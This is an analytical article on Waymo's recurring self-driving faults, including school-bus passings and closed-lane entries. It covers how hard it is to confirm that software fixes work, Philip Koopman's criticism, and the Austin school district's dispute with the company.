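Suppose a planner compares two plans as it nears a merge. Braking among the merging cars gets a penalty of 3. Driving between two cones into an empty lane gets a penalty of 2, so the planner chooses the empty lane. The engineers raise the penalty for crossing a line of cones to 10, and the car now brakes. At the next closure there are no cones, only a patrol car weaving across the road and an empty shoulder beside it. The new penalty never applies, and the planner again picks the way that is free of traffic. (Waymo has not published how its software weighs such plans, so this only illustrates the problem.)

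Better recognition has the same limit, because a closure can be marked by signs on a ramp, cones, barrels, parked trucks or a police officer. A network that has learned more about some of these may still not recognise a closure marked by the others. The planners in Fail2Drive had a similar weakness when they relied on a familiar warning sign or cone. Waymo's system is far more capable and has trained on far more varied roads, but its closed-lane failures also recurred in a different form.

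The same violation can have unrelated causes. Waymo removed one cause of its cars illegally passing school buses, the priority-vehicle fault, and in January a car passed a bus because a person gave it a wrong answer. An update can also create a fault, as the August release did by changing the prediction method that a feature relied on, though the feature had worked acceptably until then. None of the recall reports mentions the onboard validation layer that is supposed to check plans against traffic law, so they don't explain why it let these plans through.

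It also takes time to find out whether a fix has worked. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. Suppose that means 3,000. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation, or ten weeks of driving, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Eighteen days after finishing the November update, the company said performance had improved. Even a perfect record over those 18 days would only have shown a rate below about one in 2,600, which could still mean about one violation a week.

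### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, asks why anyone should believe the next announcement that a problem is fixed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes for the school bus problem. He adds that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and evidently did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo's explanation of the August release supports him. The problem could not have been predicted from the company's crash statistics, because they pool several years of software.

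Koopman adds that he would expect a system trained end to end to struggle in rare situations with special rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this caused the incidents, and the recall report only partly supports the idea. The fault it describes came from a new prediction method combined with a feature that Waymo had deliberately designed. That seems more like two parts of a system working badly together than a network that never learned the rule.

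Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses even before the fixes. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim is easy to check. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report doesn't give the rates. Violation counts also depend on where violations are recorded, and most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, measured on the same camera-equipped buses. Human drivers are not a high standard, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus.

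The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district wrote, in a letter quoted by Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". A reader replied to Koopman that if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations. That would be a strong argument if the only choice were between running the whole service and closing it, but the district's request would have let Waymo keep operating at other times.

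In the other two cases, Waymo did limit its cars' exposure to the hazard while it worked on a fix. It restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the incident, and freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area work zones. Avoiding school buses would have been harder because they stop on streets all over a city, and keeping cars off the road while the buses were running would have cost Waymo part of its morning and afternoon business. Koopman suggests cheaper measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the bus-tracking apps to route around stops. He also wants companies to say in advance when they will stop driving after repeated violations, and to give outsiders a say in the decision.
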